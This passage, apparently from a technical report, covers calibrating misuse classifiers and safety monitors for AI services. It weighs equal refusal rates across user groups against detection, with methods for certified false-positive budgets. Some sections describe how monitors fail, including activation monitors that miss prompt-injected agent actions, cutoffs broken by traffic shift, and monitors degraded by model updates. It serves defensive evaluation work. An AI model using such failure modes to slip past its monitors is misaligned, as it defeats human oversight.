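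It could also keep exact equality and get detection back to 74.1%, but it would have to raise the budget from 1% to 1.86% in both groups. It would then refuse nearly twice as many harmless requests overall, although B's rate would still be far below the 5.15% under the best rule.

The approximation for small gaps is badly off here, giving a loss of 5.0 points when the true loss is 8.1. The formula assumes that each ROC curve has constant curvature from f_g* to α, but the curvature of B's curve is more than 20 times as large at a false-positive rate of 1% as at 5.15%. Using the curvature at 1% instead gives a loss of 60 points. For a gap this large, the operator should read the detection rates directly from the two ROC curves.

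### Who is refused more and who less

With a fixed false-positive budget, refusing fewer harmless requests from one group means refusing more from another. Suppose group A sends 9,000 harmless requests and group B sends 1,000. Every rule in the tables refuses 100 of these 10,000. When B sends half of the misuse, the best rule refuses 49 from A and 51 from B. Requiring exactly equal refusal rates moves 41 of those refusals from B to A, for a total of 90 from A and 10 from B.

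The equal-refusal constraint lowers the chance that a harmless request is refused from about 1 in 19 to 1 in 100 for someone in B, and raises it from about 1 in 185 to 1 in 100 for someone in A. Each person in B, the smaller group, gains far more than each person in A loses, though the total number of harmless requests refused stays the same. Whether this is a good trade also depends on the 8.1-point loss in detection, since the undetected misuse may harm people who belong to neither group.

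Equal refusal rates don't always help the group with the less accurate classifier. In the earlier variant where B's harmless and harmful scores were only one standard deviation apart, the best cutoffs refused 0.20% of B's harmless requests. Exact equality would raise that rate to 1%, five times as high. Detection in B would rise from 3% to 9%, but overall detection would fall from 68.7% to 68.4%. An operator that adopted the constraint to help B would therefore make most of its members worse off. A one-sided limit, which only stops B's rate from exceeding A's, would avoid this.

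Without a fixed false-positive budget, equalizing false-positive rates may help nobody who sends harmless requests. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with two groups, in which 50% and 30% of people are actual positives. A single cutoff of 0.50 on a calibrated score produces false-positive rates of 26.7% and 9.3%. Lowering the second group's cutoff to 0.30 raises its rate to 26.9%, nearly the same as the first group's. This improves detection in the second group, where the share of actual positives missed falls from 52.6% to 26.6%. But innocent people in that group are now flagged almost three times as often, and those in the first group are no better off.

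An operator that promises equal refusal should therefore also state its overall false-positive budget. It could keep a promise of "the same false-positive rate for everyone" at any rate, including one that makes the service worse for every group.

### Strict budgets

A shared cutoff tends to treat groups less equally as the budget shrinks. In the running example, group B sends 10% of the harmless requests, but a shared cutoff gives it 20% of the false positives at a 10% budget, 28% at 1% and 38% at 0.05%. A smaller budget requires a higher cutoff, so only the extreme tail of each group's harmless scores lies above it. In that tail, a modest difference in average scores produces a large proportional difference in false-positive rates.

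*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) reports the same pattern for surveillance alerts. At an alert cutoff of 5, each group's share of false alerts roughly matched its share of the population. At a cutoff of 8, Asian-Pacific Islander men, who had the highest exposure, made up 2% of the population but 17% of false alerts. Black women, who had the lowest exposure, made up 4.6% of the population and almost none of the false alerts. So an operator that tightens its overall budget to reduce over-refusal may make the remaining refusals more unequal.

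Requiring equal refusal rates can also lose a larger share of the detectable misuse when the budget is strict. When B sends half of the misuse and α is 0.05%, the best cutoffs refuse 0.024% of A's harmless requests and 0.286% of B's, and detect 35.3% of misuse. Cutoffs with exactly equal refusal rates detect 30.0%. The loss of 5.3 points is smaller than the 8.1 points lost at a 1% budget, but it is 15% of the misuse that the best cutoffs detect, compared with 11% at the 1% budget.

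The approximation above is therefore safe only when the gap is small compared with α. A gap of 0.1 percentage points is minor at a 1% budget, but it is twice the budget at 0.05%. The ROC curves also bend far more sharply at such low rates, with B's curve bending about 170 times as sharply at a false-positive rate of 0.05% as at 1%.

Tolerances in percentage points also stop being useful. Even if every false positive fell on B, a 0.05% overall budget would limit B's rate to 0.5%, so a one-point tolerance would rule out nothing. The operator can limit the ratio instead, for example by requiring that B's rate be at most r times A's. Fan and colleagues cap the difference between groups' error rates in their version of the lemma, but a cap on the ratio works just as well, because f_B − r·f_A ≤ 0 is also a linear constraint. If it binds, the best rates are

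f_A = α/(b_A + r·b_B) and f_B = r·α/(b_A + r·b_B).

With r = 2 and a 0.05% budget, the refusal rates for honest users are 0.045% in A and 0.091% in B. If B sends half of the misuse, detection is 32.2%, which recovers 2.2 of the 5.3 percentage points that exact equality would lose. B's honest users would still be refused twice as often as A's, compared with 12 times as often under the best rule.

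## Published experiments on the loss from equalising error rates

In the invented examples, equalising refusal rates lowered detection by anywhere from almost nothing to 8 points. Few researchers have measured this loss on real data, and apparently none have published a measurement for a misuse classifier. The closest evidence comes from lending, bail, fraud and watermark detection.

### A cap on missed harm instead of refusals

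Fan and colleagues' NP-EO method combines a Neyman-Pearson (NP) limit with a fairness constraint called equal opportunity (EO). Their running example is a bank deciding on loans. The bank tries to reject as few good payers as possible while accepting at most a share α of future defaulters and keeping the gap between two groups' rejection rates for good payers below ε.

A defaulter corresponds to a harmful request and a good payer to a harmless one. Applied to misuse, NP-EO therefore caps the share of harmful requests that get through and minimises refusals of harmless ones. A false-positive budget instead caps refusals of harmless requests, and the classifier minimises undetected misuse within that cap. Narrowing the refusal gap between groups therefore leads to more refusals overall under NP-EO and more undetected misuse under a false-positive budget.

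Their two-group example, which served earlier as a false-positive budget of 10%, reads differently in the bank's labels. High scores are now safe. Harmful requests average 0 and harmless ones 4, with a standard deviation of 1 in the first group and 3 in the second. The system refuses everything below the cutoff and may let through 10% of harmful requests. The refusal rates for harmless requests are:

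| Rule | First group | Second group | Overall | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cutoff of 2.56 | 7.5% | 31.6% | 19.5% | 24.1 points |
| NP-EO cutoffs of 3.20 and 2.53 | 21.2% | 31.2% | 26.2% | 10.0 points |

The system closes the gap almost entirely by refusing the first group nearly three times as often. The second group hardly benefits, because refusing it less often would exceed the cap. Its harmful and harmless scores overlap so much that it already accounts for nearly all the harm that gets through.

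The example also understates the loss because it starts from the shared cutoff instead of the best unconstrained rule, which would refuse 18.2% of harmless requests with a gap of 31 points. Compared with that rule, narrowing the gap to 10 points adds 8.0 points of wrongful refusals, rather than the 6.7 in the table.

### The price of certainty

A cutoff that meets a limit on one sample may break it on new data, so Fan and colleagues require each limit to hold with high probability. One version of their algorithm caps missed harm in each group separately. The other caps only the overall rate, which leaves more room to reduce refusals.

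They tested both in a simulation with 800 harmful and 1,200 harmless training cases per group, repeated 1,000 times. They aimed to break each limit in at most 5% of runs. For comparison they used FairBayes, which limits only the gap, and a cost-sensitive method, which puts a price on each type of error and on the gap. With a 10% cap on missed harm and a 10-point limit on the gap, the averages were:

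| Method | Harm missed | Harmless refused | Gap | Runs over the harm cap | Runs over the gap limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NP-EO, a cap in each group | 3.8% | 64.8% | 5.3 points | 0% | 5.1% |
| NP-EO, one overall cap | 8.1% | 49.2% | 4.4 points | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| Cost-sensitive | 10.2% | 39.9% | 8.4 points | 63.9% | 33.3% |
| FairBayes | 28.5% | 13.9% | 4.7 points | 100% | 0.7% |

Ensuring that the cap was met raised wrongful refusals more here than equalising error rates did. Raising the gap limit from 10 to 20 points lowered wrongful refusals by only 4 to 5 points under each of the first three methods, while the difference between methods was as large as 25 points. The cost-sensitive method refuses less because it aims to meet the cap only on average, so it exceeds the cap in most runs.

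Fan and colleagues then used records of 30,000 Taiwanese credit-card holders from 2005, 22% of whom defaulted. The groups were men and women, the cap on accepted defaulters was 10%, and the gap limit was 5 points. With the cap alone, the classifier rejected 70.1% of good payers and had an average gap of 5.0 points. NP-EO with one overall cap halved the gap to 2.5 points and still rejected 70.1%. The version with a cap in each group reduced the gap to 2.2 points but rejected 71.9%.

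Most of those extra 1.8 points probably come from the more cautious version's caution, since the less cautious version got almost the same gap without them. The more cautious version also accepted fewer defaulters (8.1% against 8.8%). Equalising the rates caused almost no loss in itself, as one would expect when the gap is 5 points and the refusal rate is 70%.

### Pretrial detention

Corbett-Davies and colleagues found a clearer loss. They value a detention rule by the violent crime it prevents, minus a fixed cost for each person detained. Under equal false-positive rates, their best rule gives each racial group its own risk cutoff. The best rule has the same form when a court must detain a fixed number of people.

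"Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness" (Corbett-Davies et al., 2017) estimates the loss from records of 3,377 black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida. Its risk model did not use race, each simulated policy detained 30% of defendants, and the results were averaged over 100 random splits of the data. Among defendants with no later arrest for a violent crime, a single cutoff detained 14% of the white defendants and 32% of the black defendants. Equalising these rates while still detaining 30% overall raised violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 7%. Of the people detained under the equalised rates, 14% were low-risk defendants whom the single cutoff would have released.

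The 7% is a relative increase in missed crime, not a seven-point drop in detection. If the single cutoff caught half of the future violent offenders, a 7% increase in those missed would lower detection from 50% to 46.5%.

Detaining a fixed share of defendants is a review budget, so if fewer of the people detained would have offended, more of them would have done no harm. Likewise, an operator that equalised refusal rates across user groups under a review budget could both miss more misuse and refuse more harmless requests.

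Both results depend on arrests, which are an imperfect record of crime. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, some of the measured gap and loss comes from policing.

Equality was expensive in Broward County because the groups' risk scores differed. Black defendants more often had prior arrests, which strongly predict new ones, so more of them had high scores. A formula in Pombal, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions*, shows how prevalence feeds into false positives. For group g,

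FPR_g = [π_g/(1 − π_g)] × [(1 − precision_g)/precision_g] × TPR_g.

If a classifier has the same precision and detection rate in two groups, its false-positive rate in each group is proportional to that group's odds of harm. Pombal and colleagues added an artificial group label to more than 500,000 bank-account applications, about 1% of them fraudulent. When they made fraud four times as common in one group, ordinary models gave that group more false positives and fewer misses.

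### Fraud detection

Fraud detection resembles misuse detection more closely than lending or bail decisions do, because harm is rare and banks limit false positives directly. *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization* (2021) describes a bank that wants to catch as much fraud as possible while flagging under 5% of honest applicants and keeping false-positive rates equal across age groups.

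In *FairGBM* (2022), Cruz, Belém and colleagues trained decision-tree models under a constraint to equalise error rates across groups, and included account-opening fraud among their tests. They reported little to no loss of predictive performance. But retraining changes the scores as well as the decisions, so the result does not isolate the loss from moving the cutoffs of a finished classifier. The bank-fraud datasets described in *Turning the Tables* (2022) would suit a test of that loss, since their standard measures are detection at a 5% false-positive rate and the ratio between groups' false-positive rates.

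### A direct comparison, for watermarks

One experiment compares a shared cutoff with equal false-positive rates at the same overall budget. *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) studies detectors for watermarks, which are hidden statistical signals in AI-written text. Unwatermarked text corresponds to harmless requests. The researchers generated 500 watermarked and 500 unwatermarked texts in each of 11 languages. They tested one cutoff with a 1% false-positive rate over all languages, and separate cutoffs with a 1% rate in each language.

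They repeated this for 36 combinations of watermark, language model and type of prompt. Separate cutoffs never lowered average detection by more than about half a percentage point, and in 27 combinations they changed it by less than 5 points. In two others, detection rose from 0% to 79.9% and from 21.5% to 79.4%.

The first of those jumps arose mostly because the model had produced some text in the wrong language, which pushed the shared cutoff far too high. Differences between languages had little to do with it. After Nemecek and colleagues removed that text and reset the shared cutoff, it detected 98.7%. In the second case the problem remained, and separate cutoffs did remedy it.

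These results support the earlier calculation that equal refusal can beat a shared cutoff when one group's scores are shifted. They are weaker evidence about the cases where equal refusal loses a lot of detection, because every language had the same share of watermarked text. They also don't compare equal rates with the best possible division of the false-positive budget.

### What error rates by language can show

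Nobody appears to have published this comparison for a misuse or toxicity classifier, though several studies come close. *How AI Fails* (2025) plots a toxicity model's false-positive rate at every cutoff, and finds it higher for African American English than for standard English at all but the most extreme cutoffs. Those curves are enough to choose cutoffs that equalise the rates, but measuring the resulting loss in detection also requires the detection rates at each cutoff. *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (2025) tried to close a similar dialect gap through training, with almost no effect, and did not adjust the cutoffs. Even outside safety, *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) noted that developers had tested few proposed fairness methods in real-world systems.

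Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, came closest. Their detector scores a request by its similarity to the nearest of 13,811 English jailbreak prompts. On one test set, with the other languages machine-translated from English, it had these rates:

| Language | False positives, shared cutoff | Detection, shared cutoff | Own cutoff | False positives, own cutoff | Detection, own cutoff |
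|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80.1% | 98.1% | 0.79 | 1.3% | 27.2% |
| Russian | 43.9% | 81.6% | 0.74 | 1.4% | 24.3% |
| Chinese | 37.9% | 78.0% | 0.74 | 1.5% | 23.0% |
| Arabic | 29.0% | 69.9% | 0.73 | 1.7% | 23.5% |

The shared cutoff appears to be 0.66, because the rates fit those at neighbouring cutoffs. Alanova and colleagues chose 0.66 to keep false positives near 1%, but the rate on this test was far above that. English speakers have the highest false-positive rate, probably because harmless English text resembles the English jailbreaks more than harmless translated text does. Using a separate cutoff for each language makes both rates similar across languages.

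The drop in detection between the two halves of the table doesn't measure the loss from equalising error rates, because the halves have very different overall false-positive rates. That loss can still be bounded. An operator can reach any point on the straight line between two points on the ROC curve by choosing at random between their cutoffs, so the line is a lower bound on achievable detection. If the curve is concave, extending the line past either point gives an upper bound there. Every ROC curve includes the points where the classifier flags nothing and where it flags everything, so those two points are always known.

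If the four languages send equal traffic, the shared cutoff flags 47.7% of harmless requests and detects 81.9% of harmful ones. The other rates that Alanova and colleagues report imply that equal refusal at 47.7% would detect at least 82.2% of harmful requests. Sampling error could easily account for the difference, but equal refusal would lose almost no detection compared with the shared cutoff.

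Astroware's smaller HaloGuard classifier had false-positive rates of 22.1% for English and 68.5% for what is probably Hindi. If traffic were split equally between the two languages, equalising their false-positive rates while keeping the overall rate the same would put both at 45.3%. Hindi detection would fall from 94.2% to between 62% and 90%, while English detection could rise by at most 0.3 points. Overall detection would drop by 2 to 16 points.

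At a budget of 0.05%, the same reasoning gives a detection rate for Hindi anywhere between 0.07% and 82%, so one pair of error rates measured at a loose cutoff is useless for choosing a strict cutoff. *IndicGuard* (2026) reports only an F1 score for each language, which is even less informative.

Comparing both error rates across groups can suggest why the groups differ. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 on replies that quote hate speech in order to oppose it. The target groups with more false positives mostly had higher detection rates too, which is the pattern a shift in scores would produce. The test itself can also create differences between groups. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), one model wrongly flagged 13 harmless statements about Black people (10.4%) and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of the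 13 involved reclaimed slurs, which the test included only for some groups.

### From loose budgets to strict ones

The published losses differ partly because the studies measure different things. Fan and colleagues count extra refusals, Corbett-Davies and colleagues count extra crime, and the watermark study starts from a shared cutoff that may already be inefficient. The gaps between groups also differed in size. On the credit-card records, rejection rates for men and women who paid on time averaged 70% and differed by only 5 percentage points, while in Broward County one group's false-positive rate was more than twice the other's.

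All of these experiments also used far looser budgets than a misuse classifier would. Even the 1% limit in the watermark study is 20 times Anthropic's 0.05%. With a budget that strict, the cutoff lies in the extreme tail of the harmless scores, where the differences between groups may be quite different from those at looser cutoffs.

The two-group example shows how much this can matter. Return to the false-positive reading, in which harmless scores average 0 and harmful ones 4, and each group sends half of each kind:

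| Budget | First group's false-positive rate, best rule | Second group's false-positive rate, best rule | Detection, best rule | Detection, equal refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9% | 18.1% | 81.8% | 75.9% |
| 0.05% | 0.096% | 0.0036% | 41.0% | 39.3% |

At a 10% budget, the best rule refuses the second group almost ten times as often as the first, so equal refusal would help the second group's honest users. At 0.05%, the best rule hardly refuses the second group, because its scores are so widely spread that flags there catch little misuse for each honest user refused. Equal refusal would raise that group's refusals about 14-fold. It would lower detection by 1.7 points, compared with 5.9 points at the 10% budget.

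Real scores may not have normal tails, so these numbers don't predict results for any actual classifier. But they show that a loss measured in lending or bail can't be applied to a budget below 1%, even as a rough guide to which group would benefit. The cause of the gap matters in both settings, because equalising error rates loses little when the gap comes from a shift in scores but can lose a lot when it comes from a real difference in prevalence. To learn the size of the loss, an operator would have to measure each group's false-positive and detection rates near the cutoff it intends to use.

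## How much data a group-specific cutoff needs

Under the equal-refusal rule, each group's cutoff is the 1−α quantile of its harmless scores, which an operator has to estimate from a calibration set. At a budget of 0.05%, only one harmless request in 2,000 scores above the cutoff, so even a large calibration set contains few of the high scores that determine the estimate.

### Why the sample quantile overshoots about half the time

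The obvious method, taking the lowest cutoff that flags at most a share α of the calibration set, can exceed the false-positive budget. The highest scores in a sample are sometimes lower than usual by chance, which makes the cutoff too low. With 10,000 harmless requests and a 0.05% budget, the cutoff flags five of them, and there is a 62% chance that the true false-positive rate is over budget.

In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated the problem with 1,000 data sets of about 500 harmless cases each and a 5% budget. Only about half of the resulting cutoffs stayed within the budget. Cross-validation, which averages the error rate over five parts of the data, did no better.

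Huang shows that a classifier whose score and cutoff are fitted on the same data exceeds its false-positive limit even on average, because the score also fits chance features of the sample. The requests used to set the cutoff should therefore not be used to train the score.

### The order-statistic method

Tong, Feng and Li's remedy is to choose a slightly higher cutoff, just high enough that the chance of overshooting is at most a small number δ, such as 5%:

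1. Set aside n harmless requests that the classifier has not trained on.
2. Score them and sort the scores from lowest to highest, t₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ t₍ₙ₎.
3. For each rank k, compute v(k) = Σ C(n, j)(1−α)ʲαⁿ⁻ʲ, summing over j from k to n.
4. Take the lowest k with v(k) ≤ δ, and flag every request that scores above t₍ₖ₎.

The formula in step 3 gives the probability that a cutoff at rank k exceeds the false-positive budget. This happens only if the cutoff falls below the true 1−α quantile, which means that at least k of the n calibration scores lie below that quantile. Each score does so with probability 1−α, so the number of scores below the quantile follows a binomial distribution, and v(k) is its upper tail. The calculation requires no assumption about the shape of the score distribution or the quality of the classifier.

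The highest possible choice is k = n, the highest harmless score in the sample. It overshoots with probability (1−α)ⁿ, when all n scores happen to fall below the true quantile. If even this exceeds δ, no rank will do. The method therefore needs

n ≥ log δ / log(1−α).

With δ = 5%, the minimum is 299 harmless requests for a 1% budget, 2,995 for 0.1% and 5,990 for 0.05%, or about 3/α.

An operator with exactly the minimum has to use the highest harmless score it has seen as the cutoff. This is usually far too strict. Suppose harmless scores average 0 and harmful ones 3, with a standard deviation of 1, as in group A of the running example. With a 0.05% budget and δ = 5%:

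| Calibration requests | Flagged in the calibration set | Median true false-positive rate | Median detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,990 | 0 | 0.012% | 25% |
| 20,000 | 4 | 0.023% | 31% |
| 100,000 | 38 | 0.039% | 36% |
| 1,000,000 | 463 | 0.046% | 38% |
| Distribution known exactly | – | 0.050% | 39% |

A cutoff set from the minimum sample is enough to protect honest users, but it misses more than a third of the misuse that the classifier could detect. Most of this loss disappears by 100,000 requests.

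### An audit that followed the rules

Gao applied this method to activation monitors, which predict an AI agent's behaviour from its internal activations. One test used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. The monitors had to predict whether the agent would carry out those instructions.

Gao ran each case ten times and set the cutoffs on 100 calibration cases. The monitor that ranked individual attempts best had an area under the ROC curve of 0.922. At the cutoff for a 5% budget, it detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt.

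Two other monitors exceeded their 10% false-alarm budgets, raising alarms on 18.7% and 20.0% of 75 test cases with safe attempts. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of a rate of 18.7% or more would have been only 0.2%. The harmless test cases must therefore have differed from those in the calibration set, and a larger calibration set of the same kind would not have helped. Still, 75 cases are too few to measure the rate well, since the 95% interval around 18.7% runs from 10.6% to 29.3%.

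In another test, with a web-browsing agent, Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases for calibration. The method needs at least 29 for a 10% false-positive budget and 59 for a 5% budget, so it set no cutoff and the monitor never raised an alarm. The false-positive rate was therefore zero, which Gao rightly does not count as a success.

The audit also shows why an operator must decide what counts as one case. False alarms accumulate over the attempts in a task, as they do over the requests in a session. If each attempt has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in ten attempts is 40.1% if the attempts are independent, and anywhere from 5% to 50% if they are related. An operator that wants to limit interruptions per task should calibrate on the highest score in each task. Each task then counts as only one case, so calibrating to a 0.05% budget requires 5,990 harmless tasks,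 however many requests they contain.

### Many groups, overlapping groups and small ones

If each group has its own cutoff, each needs the minimum number of harmless requests, and the operator has more chances to exceed the budget. If each of 20 groups has a 5% chance of exceeding it, the chance that at least one does can reach 64%. Dividing δ by the number of groups brings this back to 5%. Each group's δ is then 0.25%, and a 0.05% budget needs 11,980 harmless requests per group, or 239,600 in all.

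The number of groups matters less than the false-positive budget, because the number of requests needed per group grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. With 20 groups, each needs twice as many requests as a single group would, and with 1,000 groups, each would need only 3.3 times as many. Halving the budget doubles the number of requests each group needs.

On a service with 10 million requests a day, a group that sends 0.1% of the traffic would supply 11,980 requests in little more than a day. Labelling them is harder than collecting them, but the cutoff depends only on the highest harmless scores, so reviewers can work down from the highest score and stop once they have found enough harmless requests. The method assumes that requests are independent. If 50 chemists sent all 11,980, the sample would contain much less information than 11,980 independent requests.

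Many users belong to more than one group. A service with 20 languages and 10 professions could treat each of the 200 combinations as its own group, but it would then need 16,584 requests for each, or 3.3 million in all. It would need less data if it calibrated a cutoff for each of the 30 languages and professions separately and gave each user the highest cutoff among their groups. This takes 12,791 requests per group, and the same request can count towards both a language and a profession. Every group's false-positive rate stays within the budget because no member has a cutoff below the group's own. But the rates may no longer be equal, and detection falls among people who belong to several groups.

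*False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) describes a stricter method, which divides δ among the groups in the calibration data, computes a cutoff for each and applies the strictest to everyone. The resulting guarantee covers every group in the calibration data but does not extend to groups missing from it.

A group too small to reach the minimum can share a cutoff with similar groups, such as speakers of related languages. The guarantee then covers only the pool, so one group's false-alarm rate can still be far above the budget. For example, one of Gao's comparison monitors, which read the visible text, had an overall false-alarm rate of 2.7% at the 5% budget. Both of its false alarms came from tasks in the messaging app Slack, where the rate was 14.3%. Gao had too few cases to certify a cutoff for each type of task.

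The alternative is to assume how the scores are distributed. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, had rare diseases in mind when they derived a cutoff that requires no minimum sample size if the data are normally distributed. A well-known lung cancer data set, for example, has only 31 patients with one of its two cancer types, while the order-statistic method would need 59 at a 5% limit. At a budget of 0.05%, however, the operator would be extrapolating into the tail of the distribution, where a small group has almost no data to test the assumption.

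### Conformal calibration keeps to the budget on average

Conformal calibration is a popular alternative that needs less data and promises less. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, apply it to classifiers that screen email for phishing. For a new message x, they count how many of n legitimate calibration messages score at least as high and compute

p(x) = (1 + count)/(n + 1).

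The system flags the message if p(x) ≤ α. A legitimate message is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 messages, so the chance of flagging it is at most α.

That chance is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. For a 0.05% budget, conformal calibration needs only 1,999 harmless requests, a third of the order-statistic minimum. With 1,999, the cutoff is again the highest harmless score, and the average false-positive rate is exactly 0.05%. But the true rate exceeds 0.05% in 37% of calibrations. With 100,000 requests, it exceeds 0.05% in 48% of calibrations, though usually only by a small amount.

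Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compared the two kinds of guarantee on monitors that can stop a language model partway through an answer. Monitors with control on average detected more incorrect answers, as expected from their less cautious cutoff. The researchers suggest the stronger guarantee when a single violation would be serious and there is enough calibration data.

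An operator can also calibrate each group separately in this way. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026) did so for software that checks surgical videos for a view surgeons need before they cut. The group-specific limits held on average, but 19 to 32% of the calibrated systems broke at least one limit. The certified alternative was safer but less useful; with one of the two scoring models, it confirmed 6 of 62 adequate videos in time, compared with 11 for the conformal version.

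An average guarantee has some appeal for equal refusal because it aims at the same rate in every group. But it does little for a group whose one cutoff turns out too low, since that cutoff stays in use until the next calibration. Bista and colleagues also note that their guarantee does not cover detection or fairness between subgroups.

### Tied scores

Both methods remain valid when many requests have the same score, as long as the classifier flags only scores strictly above the cutoff, but these ties can lower the detection rate. When Bista and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o for the probability that an email was phishing, the models gave only 11 and 10 different values, respectively. With false positives limited to 1%, conformal calibration left GPT-4o with a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a detection rate of 56%, because the next available cutoff would have flagged too many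 legitimate emails.

Averaging three GPT-4o answers, sampled with some randomness, produced 105 different values and raised detection to 73%. Breaking ties at random raised it to 80%, but 17% of decisions then depended on the random draw. Some classifiers can't produce finer scores. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes one that puts 99.8% of its scores at zero or one and keeps only about a tenth of its detection at a 1% false-positive budget.

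### Harmful requests labelled as harmless

Reviewers will miss some misuse and leave it in the calibration set. These requests tend to score high, which raises the cutoff. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (Yao, Rava and colleagues, 2021) shows that the false-positive rate still stays within budget, but detection can fall sharply. In the paper's example, harmless scores average 0 and harmful ones 2, the budget is 5%, and 15% of the supposedly harmless cases are in fact harmful. The cutoff rises from 1.64 to 2.52, which lowers the actual false-positive rate to 0.6% and detection from 64% to 30%.

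Under a strict budget, even a small amount of misuse mislabeled as benign can noticeably lower detection. In the example behind the table above, suppose one in 1,000 calibration requests is unnoticed misuse. At a 0.05% budget, the true false-positive rate falls to 0.02% and detection falls from 39% to 30%. If reviewers miss more misuse in languages they know poorly, speakers of those languages will get higher cutoffs than intended, and refusal rates will no longer be equal.

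Yao and colleagues correct for this by estimating how much the mislabelled cases inflate the apparent false-positive rate and lowering the cutoff accordingly. The operator has to supply a figure for the amount of mislabelling and be confident that the true amount is higher. The guarantee failed when the estimates were only right on average.

The opposite mistake is worse for honest users. If reviewers leave out harmless requests because they look suspicious, the calibration set loses high scores and the cutoff ends up too low. Bista and colleagues warn that confirmed-legitimate cases are never a random sample, since some kinds of message are easier to confirm than others.

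### New traffic and updated models

Every guarantee so far assumes that future harmless requests resemble the calibration set, so a change in what honest users ask can seriously weaken these guarantees. A change in the amount of misuse does not weaken them by itself. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (Rava and Gang, 2026) notes this for a related method.

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a guardrail for AI agents whose cutoffs flagged none of 192 harmless calibration replies from either of two models. The guardrail flagged 8% of one model's harmless replies and 36% of the other's when the request templates and source formats were new. With no flags in 192 replies, the true calibration rate could plausibly be as high as about 1.5%, so most of the increase must come from the new material.

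Bista and colleagues show that if the distribution of harmless traffic shifts by ε, measured as the largest change in the probability of any kind of request, the false-positive rate is at most α + ε. A shift of 0.1 percentage points hardly matters for a 5% budget but could triple the false-positive rate for a 0.05% budget.

Updating the model can also change the scores. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained monitors on two open models, then updated the models without changing the monitors. Storing the model's weights at lower precision reduced the area under the ROC curve by 0.05 or more in 2% of tests. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights, did so in 43%. Across all the updates, the detection rate of monitors for harmful prompts fell by a median of 10 percentage points at a 1% false-positive rate. Each test had at most about 150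 harmless prompts, so the 1% rate depends on one or two of them.

In a follow-up test, Duan repaired every damaged monitor by realigning the new activations with the old ones, without new labels. An operator should still rescore its calibration set and recompute the cutoffs after each update, as Bista and colleagues recommend. If the cutoffs are group-specific, the operator has to repeat the calculation for every group.

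### A small gap takes more data than a cap

Raising a group's cutoff never increases its false-positive rate, so an operator can always meet a cap by setting the cutoff high enough. But raising one group's cutoff may widen the gap between groups, so limiting that gap requires tight upper and lower bounds on both groups' rates. Fan and colleagues allow a tolerance ε because no method that learns from a finite sample can be expected to make two groups' true rates exactly equal.

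Caps of 0.05% in two groups already guarantee a gap of at most 0.05 percentage points. Suppose the operator wants a gap of at most 0.01 points. It aims both cutoffs at a rate of α, using n calibration requests in each group. Each true rate then varies around α with a standard deviation of about √(α/n), and the difference between them varies with a standard deviation of about √(2α/n). To keep the difference within ε in 95% of calibrations, the operator needs

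n ≈ 2 × 1.96² × α/ε².

For α = 0.05% and ε = 0.01 points, this is about 384,000 requests per group, 64 times the minimum for a cap. Halving the tolerated gap quadruples the number. Methods that bound the error at every possible cutoff at once need far more data. With the bound in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026), whose slack shrinks only as 1/√n, fixing one group's rate to within 0.01 points would take 184 million requests.

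Certified caps can give two groups different false-positive rates even when their score distributions are identical. If one group has a million calibration requests and the other has 5,990, their false-positive rates will typically be 0.046% and 0.012%, by the table above. Honest users in the larger group are then refused about four times as often, while misuse in the smaller group is more likely to get through.

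Calibrating both groups on 5,990 requests would not solve this. Each cutoff would be the highest of that group's 5,990 harmless scores, which varies so much that half the time one group's true false-positive rate would be at least three times the other's. Both rates would be within the budget, and the operator could not see the difference in its calibration data because neither group would have any flags.

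## When the group is guessed, claimed or verified

Group-specific cutoffs work only if the operator knows which group each user belongs to. The operator can usually tell a user's language from the text, but a question about a toxin rarely shows whether a pharmacologist sent it. The operator can ignore the group, guess it from the request, take the user's word for it or check credentials. The best cutoffs depend on this choice, mainly because misusers can join some groups much more easily than others.

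### The best rule that sees only the request

Suppose the operator knows the groups of the people in its calibration set, perhaps from a survey, but doesn't know the group of the person whose request it is judging. Zeng and colleagues study this case because law or ethics may rule out using group membership in individual decisions. The operator still wants to detect as much misuse as possible within its false-positive budget α while refusing groups A and B equally often.

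By Bayes' rule, the probability of request x among group g's harmless requests is

p₀g(x) = p₀(x) × P(g | x, harmless) / P(g | harmless).

Flagging x adds p₁(x) to detection and uses p₀(x) of the budget. It also widens the gap between B's false-positive rate and A's by p₀B(x) − p₀A(x). The Neyman-Pearson lemma with two limits then gives the best rule. After dividing by p₀(x), the operator should flag x when

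L(x) > k₁ + k₂ [P(B | x, harmless)/P(B | harmless) − P(A | x, harmless)/P(A | harmless)].

The constant k₁ is the Lagrange multiplier on the false-positive budget, and k₂ is the multiplier on the difference between the two groups' false-positive rates. The operator sets them so that both groups have a false-positive rate of α.

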